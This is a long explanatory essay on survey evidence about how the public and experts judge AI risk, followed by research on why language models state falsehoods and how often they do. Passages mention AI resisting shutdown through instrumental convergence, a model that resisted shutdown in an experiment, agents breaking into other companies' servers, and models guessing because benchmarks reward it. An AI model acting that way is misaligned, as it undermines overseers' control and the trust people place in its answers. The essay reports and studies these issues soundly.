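Pew Research Center ran the best-known direct comparison in 2024, asking the same questions of 5,410 US adults in August and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It published the results in April 2025. The table combines figures from Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025). "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

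| Answer | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
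| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

The public and experts disagree widely about whether AI will do good overall and how it will affect jobs, but their views on several specific harms are similar. Experts worried slightly more than the public about false information. About two-thirds of experts were highly concerned about people using AI to impersonate others, and only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to be good for elections. Around half or more of each group also worried that people don't understand what AI can do.

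The 56% in the expert column describes only the experts who replied to the survey, as Pew Research Center itself says. Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, which covered subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics. It then searched for email addresses and invited people who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI. Pew could weight its public sample to match the adult population, but there is no census of AI experts to use for weighting the expert sample.

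Those experts also disagreed among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. If women had made up half of the sample and each group's answers had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That is still about three times the public's figure, so the sample's gender balance explains only a little of the gap. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business.

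An AI expert in Pew's sense is also not necessarily an expert on AI risk. A person who presents a better method for finding tumours in scans knows a lot about how models work and where they fail, but she can't work out from that what will happen to the labour market in 2040 or whether a future agent would resist being switched off. She may never have read the safety arguments about resisting shutdown. Her career may also affect what she expects. She chose to work in the field and probably earns her living from it, and three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, which Theusch has less reason to expect.

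### What specialists in AI risk fear most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined an expert as someone who knew about AI's harms. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries. Each had either at least two years in a relevant job, such as in an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy institute, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

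The experts rated the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Among the five risks they rated most severe on average, the chance was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%. This category covers systems able to cause mass harm through deception, hacking or weapons design, whether because someone misuses them, they pursue unintended goals or they fail. The chance was 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons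 (where people deliberately use AI to do harm), 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers and 12.8% for false information. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue unintended goals, was not among the five, but its chance was about 17%, higher than that of false information. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, the chance fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for cyberattacks and weapons, 9% for misalignment and 7% for competition.

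Saeri and colleagues also asked each specialist to name the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. If the specialists had spread their three choices evenly across the 24 risks, 12.5% would have chosen each one. Even the top risk was chosen only about twice that often, and nearly three-quarters of the specialists left it out of their top three.

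The probabilities should be read with more caution than the ranking. A $100 billion loss is enough to count as a catastrophe, so these are not probabilities of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and some panel members had nominated themselves. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The survey's format may also have raised the numbers. Even with precautions, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Perhaps all 24 are that dangerous, but people with 100 points to spread over five boxes may also be reluctant to leave the last one empty.

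*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the usual source for AI researchers' views on extinction. It reports an October 2023 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other researchers were asked how likely this outcome was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, since the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Experts, like everyone else, are evidently sensitive to how a question is worded. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance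 to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The same survey helps explain how Pew's experts can be hopeful while other researchers warn of catastrophe. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists (48%) still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. A researcher can therefore answer "positive" to Pew and "5%" to AI Impacts without contradicting herself. Both surveys are old by the standards of the field. Researchers answered them before AI agents were breaking into other companies' servers, and may have become more or less optimistic since.

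Forecasters outside AI research have given lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. All of these numbers summarise personal judgements, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

### Which failures people notice

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* came closer to testing whether people recognise a risk when it appears, which is different from worrying about it. The researchers recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and asked them to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios illustrating 12 types of failure and assigned them to participants at random. In one, Waso recommends a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. In another,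 it claims that no African country begins with K.

Participants widely recognised visible failures such as hallucinations, but often missed those that begin when developers decide what data to collect and how to use it. In one scenario of this kind, a student asks about a current event and Waso replies with long excerpts from a paywalled news article. In another, Waso suggests a holiday because the user hasn't taken a trip for months, which is true but not something the user has mentioned recently. Both replies may seem like good service to someone who only considers whether they are useful.

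The finding is plausible, but the scenarios were harder to classify than that summary suggests. After specialists checked the scenarios, the researchers moved two of them, including the paywalled article, into different categories. If the researchers themselves first classified the article differently, a lay person who doesn't name the intended failure hasn't necessarily misunderstood much. Also, if the researchers divided the 960 people evenly among the 24 scenarios, each scenario had only about 40 people.

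Earlier work on image generators found a similar pattern, though. Oppenlaender and colleagues, whom the study cites, found that people generally knew about risks to society, such as job losses, but overlooked risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. People seem to learn about AI risks from the news and from AI's bad answers, and can learn little from either about where the training data came from.

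The study also shows a disagreement over who should deal with these risks. Many participants called on users and the public to act, as well as governments and companies. The Delphi panel assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. It gave users and the affected public at most moderate responsibility for any risk. One panelist argued that people who bear the harm lack the power to prevent it. Knowing more about language models wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about fairness and power.

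### Where the public is mistaken and where it weighs things differently

The public's clearest mistakes are about how AI works and what it can do, and a document or demonstration could correct them. Most differences between the public and specialists over risk are not mistakes of this kind.

Jobs are the biggest example, with the public much more worried than Pew's experts. Pew selected those experts for their work on AI, and whether AI will reduce the number of jobs over 20 years is a forecast about the economy, so their lower concern doesn't show that they know better. Reuters reported in August 2025 that 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses, at a time when unemployment stood at 4.2% and there were few signs of mass unemployment. Claims that mass unemployment had already arrived were wrong, but nobody could show that people who feared it for later decades were mistaken. The Delphi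 panel gave their fear some support, estimating an 11% chance that inequality and unemployment would cause a catastrophe by 2030 even with sensible precautions.

There is also little evidence here that the public exaggerates the risk of extinction. Only 12% chose it in Searchlight's survey. The 73% in Quinnipiac's survey only had to be somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so most were not expressing a belief that it will kill everyone. Someone who accepted the AI Impacts survey's median of 5% would have good reason to be somewhat concerned too. It would be a mistake to believe that extinction is certain or that researchers have ruled it out, but none of these questions measures how many people believe either.

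The public and the risk specialists rank AI's dangers more similarly than the argument between them suggests. Americans fear people misusing AI more than they fear AI acting on its own, and the Delphi panel also chose cyberattacks and weapons most often as a top concern. Both groups take false information seriously. Concentration of power, the specialists' second choice, is missing from most of the lists of risks in public polls, but many people might well choose it if pollsters offered it. In TechEquity's survey, 59% of the Californians thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

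Experts and the public differed most in Pew's comparison on whether AI will be good for the country, with 56% of experts and 17% of the public saying it will. Much of this gap is probably due to who expects to gain. Both groups can agree that AI will speed up medical research and put some people out of work, but disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. A researcher whose field is booming may think they do, while a truck driver who expects self-driving trucks on his motorway may not.

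## Do people who know more about AI worry more or less?

The answer depends on what people know and what they are asked to worry about. In one large survey, people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge were more worried than people who scored badly, but in another they were less worried. People's ratings of their own knowledge are an even weaker predictor of worry. Experiments show that warning people about catastrophe can make them more concerned about it, but that is different from explaining how AI works. So neither side can use these studies to blame the other's opinion on ignorance.

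The best evidence that people who know more about AI worry more is Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which sorted people by their scores on a 16-item quiz. The survey also described two kinds of future AI to them. Expert-level AI would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at almost all mental tasks.

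| Opinion | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

The 31-point gap on extinction is large, but high scorers were also more enthusiastic about curing diseases, by 23 points, so low scorers may have been less likely to call anything a good reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because low scorers were also more willing to let companies keep developing superhuman AI under current conditions (23%, compared with 13% of high scorers).

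The question's wording may also explain some of the gap. People had to rate each risk on a scale from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and 23% of the whole sample called possible extinction a bad reason. Some of them probably meant that the risk is too far-fetched to matter. Others may have missed the "not" and meant that extinction is bad. People who read hastily would also do worse on a quiz, which would widen the gap even if knowledge of AI had no effect. The question also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone can consider it a very good reason not to develop AI and still put the chance at zero.

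People who already shared the sponsor's worries could also gain two points on the quiz items about deceiving humans and resisting shutdown. Two points can't account for the whole gap, but they can lift someone from 10 correct answers to 12, the cutoff for the high group.

The groups also differed in age and education. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, while 36% of the low scorers were under 35 and 78% had not been to college. Opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older too. Bryson Gillette's report doesn't compare high and low scorers of the same age and education, so age could explain part of the result. Worry could also have led high scorers to read about AI, as they thought about its long-term effects more often than other people did.

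### A different test and the opposite result

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 1,000 online participants a 17-question test of AI literacy. Participants then rated four fears from 1 to 7, including that AI will turn against humans and that it will make them obsolete. Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear, so someone with five more correct answers would be a little under half a point less afraid, on average. The effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the Future of Life Institute's result.

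The tests measure different things. For one, the researchers took a published list of 17 skills that make up AI literacy, had Claude and ChatGPT each write a question for every skill, and picked the better of the two. The Future of Life Institute's quiz covers what AI can already do, including some alarming things. Knowing that a model has resisted shutdown in an experiment might well make a person more worried, while knowing how a model learns from data might make it seem less mysterious. The two surveys also asked about different attitudes, one about fear of AI and the other about whether a risk counts against building it.

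Tully and colleagues mainly studied who wants to use AI, and found that people who know less about it tended to be more willing to use it. In one study, 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Each additional correct answer on a 25-question test of AI knowledge went with a shift of about 0.10 points towards the human on a seven-point scale. Similar patterns appeared among 234 students asked about using a chatbot for their assignments, and in a comparison of 27 countries. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose people who know more about AI.

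Tully and colleagues favour the explanation that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks judging a joke takes a sense of humour will be amazed when a machine does it, and this amazement makes the machine attractive. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the link reversed, and participants who knew more about AI were keener on it. This supports the explanation, but the researchers measured people's sense of magic without changing it, so they can't be sure it made people more willing to use AI. The American Marketing Association, which published the study, asks in *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading customers.

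In the survey of 1,000 people, participants with lower AI literacy were more afraid of AI and thought it less capable, but were still somewhat more open to AI products. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of how worried someone is about it, since a person can let a chatbot write a wedding speech and still fear that AI will make people obsolete.

Formal training seems to have mixed effects too. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students and recent graduates, most of them from AI-related programmes at one private American university. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. They then judged ten applications, such as a hiring platform and a smart-home assistant, without being told what might go wrong. Those who specialised in AI-related subjects were more concerned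 about the named risks but saw less risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation", which assumes that the students who saw more risk were right. The survey had no correct answers to test this against, and only 23 participants came from other programmes.

### People who call themselves knowledgeable

In Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults, 46% of people who called their own knowledge of AI advanced or expert supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, similar to the 39% among those who scored lowest on the quiz. Support was also 39% among daily AI users and technology workers. It was highest, at 52%, among people who work in AI or machine learning, though a sample of that size can't include many of them.

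AI workers supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, so these groups were not simply against regulation. People could support several approaches, even contradictory ones, so the figures show openness to unrestricted development rather than a preference for it. AI workers may know things that a 16-item quiz doesn't cover, and their jobs depend on the industry.

Other studies don't confirm that self-described experts are more relaxed. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* found that when AI helped with a diagnosis, trust in the health care professional fell most among people who claimed the most AI knowledge and least among those who used AI most often. In *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*, self-reported knowledge had no significant relation to the obstacles that health workers saw to using AI. Interviews suggested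 that this was partly because some people who claimed high knowledge had only a popular-science understanding. A hospital manager gave another reason: "The more we know, the more critically we approach AI."

Much of the research relies on people's ratings of their own AI knowledge. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of studies of doctors and trainees, found 76 that assessed AI knowledge, of which 66 used self-ratings and only 10 used a test. A headline that "people who understand AI" trust it more, or less, may therefore describe people who think they understand it.

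Using AI a lot isn't the same as understanding it. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that heavy users would trust an AI company's chief executive over Congress on AI regulation, by 44% to 34%, while the public as a whole preferred Congress, by 34% to 26%. Heavy use may build trust, but people who already trust AI also have more reason to use it. The network released the poll on the day of its gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

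### Whether AI experts disagree because some haven't read the arguments

If ignorance of the safety arguments explained why AI experts disagree about extinction, experts who knew those arguments should be more worried than those who didn't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this on 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% of those emailed replied.

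Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence". This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI system told to run a warehouse can't do so if someone switches it off, so staying on helps it reach its goal. The same would be true of almost any other goal. The argument assumes that the system pursues goals and can plan well enough to see that being switched off would get in the way, but not that it fears death or was programmed to survive. People who expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own therefore reject the first assumption.

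At least 37% of the experts in Field's paper had heard of instrumental convergence, and probably more, though the paper's summary puts the figure at only 21%. In his detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

An expert can also know the idea without knowing the term. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, and some of them evidently didn't know the name for this conclusion. Knowledge of specialist terms varies within machine learning as well. For example, 43% of the experts either didn't know of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of how models learn from data, or knew it only by name.

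Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the relation was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Field nevertheless calls the relation between familiarity and concern strong in the paper's conclusion. The difference looks more striking for another term, "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than humans). Among experts who knew it, 15% thought that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

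Another explanation is that worried people choose to study AI safety and learn its vocabulary there. Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27. They made up only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, but ten very worried people who know all the terms could produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded Field's survey. A correlation among the academics alone would be a fairer test. Reading may still have persuaded some of the safety researchers, but the survey can't distinguish them from those who were worried before they started.

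Field also ran an experiment in which participants were randomly assigned to read a passage by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had caused the rise. Only 87 people got past this stage, or just over 20 per passage if they were evenly divided, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Some participants disagreed in their comments with what they had just read. One raised an objection that rereading the passage wouldn't answer, whether or not it was a good one. This participant complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that the same reasoning, applied to Moore's law, would predict impossibly small transistors.

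*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because they differ in how much they have been exposed to the main safety considerations. He found a correlation, which is compatible with that causal claim but doesn't establish it.

The experts' views also overlapped more than the idea of two camps suggests. While 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Researchers may also take a risk seriously without putting it first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which existential risk was not among AI researchers' ten most common concerns and was the biggest worry for only 3%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024),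 even some sceptics in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They knew the argument and mostly disagreed about how soon it would matter.

### What happens when people hear a warning

Experiments can show whether information changes concern, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the more worried people all end up in one group. The largest such study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

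Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. This counts against a common complaint that extinction warnings distract the public from what AI is doing now, but it doesn't settle whether they distract governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, points out that the experiments don't show how such warnings affect funding, regulators' attention or the choice of experts.

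Raising concern is also easier than getting people to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an hour-long event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, which gave people much more chance to learn about AI than reading a headline would. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

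About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of people didn't change their answer. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

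Before the event, people who had heard a lot about the arguments gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little, so familiarity was not associated with worry in this audience. This differs from Field's result, but everyone at the event had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. By the end of the evening, the people who knew least about the arguments tended to give the highest probabilities. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

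Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs, but acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it up. An hour with a persuasive capability critic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction and left them just as confident.

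## Do language models only produce lies?

Language models produce many true statements, and most of their false ones are not lies, because a lie requires an intention to deceive. A capability critic who tells newcomers that chatbots only produce lies is therefore wrong, if taken literally. Milder versions of this criticism have much better support, and the scholars best known for it make a milder version.

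### What people mean when they say a chatbot lies

Sometimes people who say a language model lied only mean that it said something false. This is the easiest version to test, because the statement can be checked against the facts without knowing how the model works. A false statement isn't always a fault, since a model asked for a story in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo should write false sentences.

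Others mean that the chatbot hallucinated, or presented a false statement as true. Researchers use the word less consistently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention a common alternative definition, any output without a basis in the training data or the user's prompt. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a framework that does not refer to truth, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. That definition counts true statements missing from Wikipedia as hallucinations and excludes errors copied from it.

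A third complaint is that chatbots are indifferent to the truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered the mark of bullshit. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A student who bluffs through an essay on a book he hasn't read wants to seem well informed and doesn't much mind whether his sentences are true, so some of them may be true and still be bullshit.

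Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces what they call soft bullshit, text made without concern for whether it is true. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they reason, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which in their view is to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, but they admit that this depends on controversial views about minds. They reject the words "lie" and "hallucination" because both imply some concern with the truth, which they think ChatGPT lacks.

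Popular versions often turn this into a fourth complaint, that chatbots lie. Lin points out that the phrase "bullshit generators" began with Frankfurt's technical sense and became a folk theory when people reused it as a general account of language models. An Italian article about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, reported a test in which the model gave a wrong answer in 86% of the cases where it didn't know the right one, and described this as lying ("mente") 86 times in 100. The figure is correct, but a wrong answer on the test doesn't show that the model had the right one and withheld it.

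The Glasgow philosophers' own argument is more careful, but it doesn't show how far to trust a chatbot. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people rely on it because its makers calibrated it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that ChatGPT can be more accurate than chance, but maintain that it is bullshitting even when it is right. Their description would therefore apply at any error rate, so it is no evidence that the error rate is high.

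Some of their supporting claims are also dated. Their account of the design fits pretraining better than post-training, in which developers reward correct answers in mathematics and code, whether or not the model comes to understand anything. They also wrote that connecting chatbots to search engines and databases did not work very well. Later tests show that web search prevents many errors but leaves many others.

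### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The paper traces such errors partly to pretraining. A model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's if it hasn't seen that birthday. Errors in the training text add to the problem, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true.

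Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Suppose someone shows the model a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and treats the model as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. The model will misjudge some share of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate when it writes statements itself has a lower limit:

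error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

A birthday that the model has never seen illustrates the factor of 2. The model can only guess whether a proposed date is right, so it misjudges about half of them. When it has to produce a date itself, 364 of the 365 options are wrong, so it errs almost every time, or about twice as often. The second term is tiny for birthdays because there are far more wrong dates than right ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A base model could therefore avoid these errors only by being badly calibrated, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything.

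The paper also estimates how common such errors should be. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This estimate uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species new to her. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many never appeared. Large models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears many times.

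Other errors come from a weakness in a particular model, which a better model can overcome. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. It receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning does not help with facts that can't be worked out, such as a stranger's birthday.

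Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, although few people would pay for such a limited program. That leaves the question of why companies' models still guess so often after post-training, when developers could teach them to decline.

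The paper's explanation is that developers train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a test instead deducts three points for an error, a model that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" only when *p* is above 75%.

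| Chance that the answer is right | Average score if an error costs nothing | Average score if an error costs 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the required confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper mistakenly lists 2 points at 75%.) Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

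This shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests. The paper reports no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and retrained a model, so it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in actual products comes from those tests. OpenAI also chooses what to reward when it trains its own models, so the leaderboards aren't the only cause.

### How often current models are wrong

A language model's error rate depends on the questions and on whether the model can search the web. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of what models know without looking anything up. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, runs the test on new models.

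The test's best-known figure, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86%, is easy to misread. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) explains that the rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, which reports the 86% rate, also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model at the time. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of all the questions, and declined or partially answered the remaining 6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rate of 50%.

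OpenAI's models have since improved on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed GPT-5.5, had a rate of 92%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra lowered the rate to 51% in September, and its share of correct answers was four percentage points higher. When Astra doesn't know the answer to one of these questions, it still gives a wrong one about half the time. Money.it had argued in its article on GPT-5.5 that the most advanced AI wasn't improving, only becoming more sure of itself when wrong, which looked right for Sol but not for Astra.

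A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model knowledgeable, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record by giving wrong answers to only about one in five of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but was well behind its rivals in general ability. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a combined score, from −100 to 100, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

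Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best combined score, 54, in early November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the test the month before, removing questions that had become too easy or public. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reasonably takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. The model could have scored 54 by getting 77% right and 23% wrong, or by getting 54% right and declining the rest, so the score doesn't mean that it got 46% wrong.

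Most people's chatbots can search the web, which makes them hallucinate much less. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that researchers in Switzerland and Germany released in 2026. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two follow-up questions from a model playing the user. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 53.8% and 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Questions about specialist details also produce more errors than everyday questions would.

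Web search helped Claude more with finding sources than with reporting their contents. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. HalluHard contradicts Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, whose claim that language models no longer hallucinate is at least as wrong as the claim that they only hallucinate.

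Chatbots did better on the kind of questions that ordinary people ask. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics.

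The errors Full Fact did find were mostly not inventions. Some chatbots presented old figures as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An outdated figure can still harm someone who misses out on a benefit because of it, but it would be odd to call it a lie when it was once true, and on some definitions it isn't even a hallucination.

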